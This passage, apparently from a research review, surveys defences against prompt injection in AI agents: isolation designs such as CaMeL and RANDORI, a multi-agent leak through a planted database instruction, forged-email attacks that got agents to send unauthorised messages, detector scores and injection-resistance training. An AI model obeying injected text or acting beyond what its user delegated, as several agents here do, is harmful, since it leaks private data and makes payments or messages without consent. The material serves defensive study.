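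Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to isolate, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the screen might show. These plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add actions to the plan, but could make the model that reads the screen report something false, which would send the agent down a harmful branch.

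Isolation can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents their own copies of CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent never passed the database text to its own privileged model, but it included a summary of that text in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed private data to the attacker. Using subagents can therefore keep each context window short and still allow untrusted text to be treated as a trusted instruction.

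Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra channel lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on the professional tasks.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI on a programming language whose security properties they proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its privileged model first practises in a simulated environment, so error messages containing real untrusted data can't influence the program it writes. Before the agent reads anything, the program can also mark which untrusted data a sensitive action may use. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75 percent of the banking runs, twice CaMeL's rate with policies on.

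Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent carried out the user's request using false information. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of information-flow defences, because blocking them would also block every genuine request of that kind.

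### When outside text has to guide the action

Such cases are central to *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), which rejects the idea that an injection is an instruction hidden in data. Suppose someone emails the agent to ask for a travel refund and says that the head of the department has approved it. The agent needs to determine whether the approval is real. A defence that blocks all influence from the email will also stop the agent from paying a genuine refund.

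To test whether detectors can make this judgement, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which claimed either that someone had already authorised the recipient's assistant to reply or merely that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version contained the usual vocabulary of an injection. In distinguishing the two versions, Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had one of 0.59, both close to chance.

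The result is good evidence against relying on these detectors, but weaker evidence against isolation. The detectors were given only the email, and even a careful person would have to ask whether the user had really authorised a reply, because the email can't establish that.

A second experiment attacked agents directly. The user had asked only for a summary or a similar read-only task, and an attacking model revised its email for up to 15 rounds in each of three attempts. The revised emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised message in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the unrevised emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Without further changes, the best emails also worked 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

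Isolation would have blocked this attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents whose planning model read the emails itself. A privileged model that had seen only the request for a summary would have written a plan with no sending step, and the forged message could not have added one. This protection fails if the user tells the agent to answer anything that needs confirming, because the plan must then contain a sending step, and the email determines whether the agent takes it.

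The paper also proves that some errors are unavoidable in such cases. If a genuine refund request and a forged one look identical to the agent even after every check it can make, the agent must pay both with the same probability, a. It wrongly pays the forged request with probability a and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − a. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or more. For example, an agent that pays the genuine request 90 percent of the time will also pay the forged one 90 percent of the time.

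The theorem doesn't show that every agent will face such a pair. A digital signature or a call to the head of the department could distinguish the two requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and their argument also depends on the claim that attackers can invent more situations than developers can build checks for. That claim is plausible, but it is a forecast about how people will use agents, not part of the proof.

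How much an agent loses by keeping untrusted text out of its context depends on how often its tasks need that text to choose an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant rarely needs it. Costa and colleagues found that in the AgentDojo benchmark, the right actions depended on what the agent read in 5 percent of office tasks, 10 percent of travel tasks and more than 40 percent of banking and Slack tasks. Benchmark requests are usually more precise than real ones, so the shares could be higher in real use.

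For these tasks, supporters of isolation would ask the user to endorse the text or limit its influence to a yes-or-no answer. Both measures help, but a user who sees too many requests may approve them without reading, and a single wrong yes could release a payment. ARGUS, the auditing defence from Weng and colleagues, also can't verify a claim when there is nothing to check it against.

Another experiment suggests that a longer context can make an agent safer. The user delegated a limited set of actions to the agent, and someone later asked for an action outside that set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 percent of these improper requests when the context contained no earlier requests, and 7.0 percent after a history of up to ten legitimate ones. The rate fell from 36.2 to 24.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 32.2 to 24.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The agents still carried out more than 90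 percent of the proper requests, so they had not just become less willing to act. The history showed them what the user's permission normally covered. An attacker who could influence that history might use it to make improper requests look normal.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also leave untrusted text in the context and train the model not to obey it, which lowers q in the exposure formula but does not change m. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much protection this training gives without isolation by running 949 attacked tasks on each model.

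| Model without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

GPT-5.5's results are the strongest evidence for training as a defense. None of the 949 attack attempts against it succeeded, so CaMeL could not have improved its security score and would have reduced the number of tasks it completed. The true success rate for attacks like these is probably below 0.4 percent. If one document in a thousand were hostile, an agent reading 500 documents would then face at most a 0.2 percent risk of a successful attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low attack success rate is weaker evidence, because the model completes so few ordinary tasks that it may also be failing at the attacker's.

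Supporters of isolation reply that these attacks don't change, whereas a real attacker can keep revising. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve such probabilistic defences with attacks adapted to each. Peters-Gill and colleagues also warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as evidence of general immunity. A measured rate is weak evidence about an attack nobody has tried, while CaMeL's guarantee against added steps holds however persuasive the attack is.

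Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at recognising what the user has permitted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave their paired emails to Llama-3.3-70B and to SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injections. When the user had authorised only reading, Llama replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign to 88.2 percent. The rates for the neutral emails were almost as high, at 49.8 and 85.1 percent, so the false claim was not the main cause. Both models had trouble recognising what the user had permitted. On a separate set of ordinary injections, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6 percent of them, compared with 89.8 percent for Llama.

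The case for training is stronger where isolation offers no guarantee. In the Lisbon task, separating the models keeps the passport scan from being sent out, but the accuracy of the summary Maria receives still depends on how well the quarantined model resists manipulation by the email it reads.
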